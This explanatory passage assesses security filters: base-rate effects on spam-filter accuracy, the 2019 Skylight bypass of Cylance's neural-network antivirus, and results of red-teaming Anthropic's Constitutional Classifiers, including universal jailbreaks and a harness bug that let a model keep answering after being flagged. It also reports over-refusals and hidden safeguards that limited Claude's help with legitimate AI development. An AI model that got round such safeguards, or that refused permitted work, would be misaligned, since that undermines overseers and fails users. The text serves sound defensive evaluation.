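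Comparable records for spam and fraud filters are harder to assemble. A time-ordered test needs a large set of dated examples, a realistic share of hostile ones and enough detail to rebuild the classifier. Mail providers and banks have all three, but the examples are private messages and payments, and publishing the details could help attackers. Pendlebury and colleagues warn against drawing conclusions about other fields from Android apps.

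An operator's accuracy figure means little without the share of inputs that are hostile. Suppose a filter catches 90 per cent of spam and wrongly blocks 1 per cent of legitimate mail. If half of all mail is spam, 99 per cent of the messages it blocks are spam. If only a tenth of all mail is spam, that falls to 91 per cent. MaMaDroid's designers reported F1 scores of up to 0.99, but 86 per cent of the apps in that test were malicious.

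### One bypass for most malware

On 18 July 2019, the Australian security firm Skylight Cyber announced a simple modification that let most malware evade Cylance PROTECT, an antivirus product that used a neural network to sort programs into malicious and harmless. The modification worked on all of the top ten malicious programs for May 2019 and on close to 90 per cent of a sample of 384, according to TechTarget's *Researchers fool Cylance AI antimalware with 'simple' bypass*. The CERT Coordination Center's official warning, *Cylance Antivirus Products Susceptible to Concatenation Bypass* (2019), gives a success rate of about 85 per cent, and 50 per cent in Cylance's own tests. SC Media reported that Cylance disputed the description of the bypass as "universal".

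This was worse than the repeated mistake in Goodfellow's argument because the attacker could reuse the method on different malware, so a defence that stores earlier inputs would not have matched the next file to any of them. Even at Cylance's lower figure, an attacker with a collection of malicious programs would need only two attempts on average to get one past the detector.

Loeb (2019) pointed out in *Skylight Says Cylance Can Be Bypassed; Cylance Says, 'Not So Fast, There!'* that Skylight had not told Cylance before publishing. Cylance sent customers an automatic update three days later. The update added checks for tampering, changed the model to detect when a few features had too much influence, and removed the features that were easiest to manipulate. The three days measure how long the repair took after disclosure. Nobody knows whether anyone had used the weakness before then.

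The CERT Coordination Center expected the update to stop this bypass and make similar ones harder to find. It thought attackers could almost certainly still evade the model by manipulating the remaining features, but it inferred this from attacks on other neural networks, such as those for face recognition, and knew of no public evidence about files. Although parts of Cylance's design were unusual, the center described the model's heavy reliance on a few details of a file as a common weakness of machine learning. It thought Skylight's method would probably reveal features open to manipulation in other security products that rely on machine learning. Cylance said that such models are "living models" that need periodic retraining.

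### Filters on AI models

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has published more than most operators about how well its filters work. In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) trained one classifier to screen requests and another to screen answers for information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They wrote rules about what to allow and forbid, then had an AI model generate training examples from the rules. When the rules change, engineers can generate new examples and retrain the classifiers.

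The classifiers cut the success rate of 10,000 machine-generated jailbreak attempts from 86 per cent to 4.4 per cent. They increased the computing required by 23.7 per cent and the share of ordinary requests refused by 0.38 percentage points. That is about 19 more refusals in the 5,000 conversations sampled, a difference that could be due to chance.

The company also looked for universal jailbreaks, meaning a single method that gets detailed answers to nearly all forbidden questions in a subject. Over two months, 183 people spent more than 3,000 hours trying to jailbreak an early prototype, and none found a method that worked on all ten test questions. But the prototype refused too many harmless requests to be practical. One apparent jailbreak came from a programming error that let the model continue briefly after a classifier had flagged its answer, so even a perfect classifier would not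 have prevented it.

Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), the announcement of the system, also reports on a week-long public challenge that February. 339 people tried to get answers to eight questions about chemical weapons while the company left the classifiers unchanged. Four people passed all eight levels, all in the last two days, and one of them used a universal jailbreak. Unlike the machine-generated attempts, the participants could adapt to the filter, with 300,000 exchanges to learn from. They also got feedback from an automatic grader on whether an answer was detailed enough, which real attackers don't get. A company that monitored its traffic might have noticed the attempts and updated the filter before anyone succeeded.

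Willison, a software developer, objected that a jailbreak that worked on only some of the questions would also reveal a gap. The later study *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) partly meets this objection by counting every attack that gets answers to more than five of eight questions with at least half the detail an unguarded model gives. It compares four versions of the filter.

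| Version | Attack attempts | Serious gaps found | Live requests refused | Computing cost of filter (first version = 100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate classifiers for requests and answers | 695,000 | 13 | 0.073% | 100 |
| One classifier for the whole exchange | 226,000 | 2 | 0.038% | 150 |
| Cheap classifier first, better one if needed | 569,000 | 5 | 0.036% | 27.8 |
| Probe of the model's own activity first, classifier if needed | 198,000 | 1 | 0.050% | 3.5 |

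The second version catches disguised answers that look harmless when read without the request. The last two versions save money by sending only suspicious exchanges to the better classifier. The probe in the fourth version adds almost no computation because it reuses numbers that the guarded model already computes.

The newest version clearly needs less computation, but it is less certain that it is more secure. If it had gaps as often as the first, 198,000 attempts would find 3.7 gaps on average, and there would be about a 12 per cent chance of finding one or none. The versions also guarded different models, and the rewards for attackers changed. Cunningham and colleagues report in a footnote that experts outside the reward programme found universal jailbreaks for the third version, using automated tools and a lot of effort. None of the attempts in the table had produced a jailbreak that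 answered all eight questions in similar detail.

Over a month of traffic, the newest version refused about one request in 2,000 (0.05 per cent), including any that were really harmful. Anthropic describes this as an 87 per cent drop from the original system's 0.38 per cent. But when Cunningham and colleagues measured the older design themselves, it refused 0.073 per cent of requests, which makes the drop about a third.

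Jailbreaks can also make a model's answers worse. Two disguises that got past the first version lowered a Claude model's score on a test of difficult science questions from 74 per cent to 32 per cent and 49 per cent. Cunningham and colleagues don't find this very reassuring, because the difference between the two lower scores suggests that attackers could find disguises that reduce performance less.

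The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* describes outside tests of several developers' models. For requests about biological misuse, testers needed 40 times as much expert effort to jailbreak one model as another released six months earlier. According to Computer Weekly, the effort rose from minutes to several hours. Protection varies between models and subjects, and the institute still found universal jailbreaks in every system it tested. This is strong evidence that a new filter will have gaps too, but it doesn't prove that every possible filter must have them.

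NIST recommends constant monitoring and updates, but updates can make a filter worse for honest users. In June 2026, Anthropic apologised for hidden safeguards that limited its Claude Fable 5 model's help with developing advanced AI. A spokesperson told Fortune (2026) that users might get more false positives while the company refined the classifiers against new threats.
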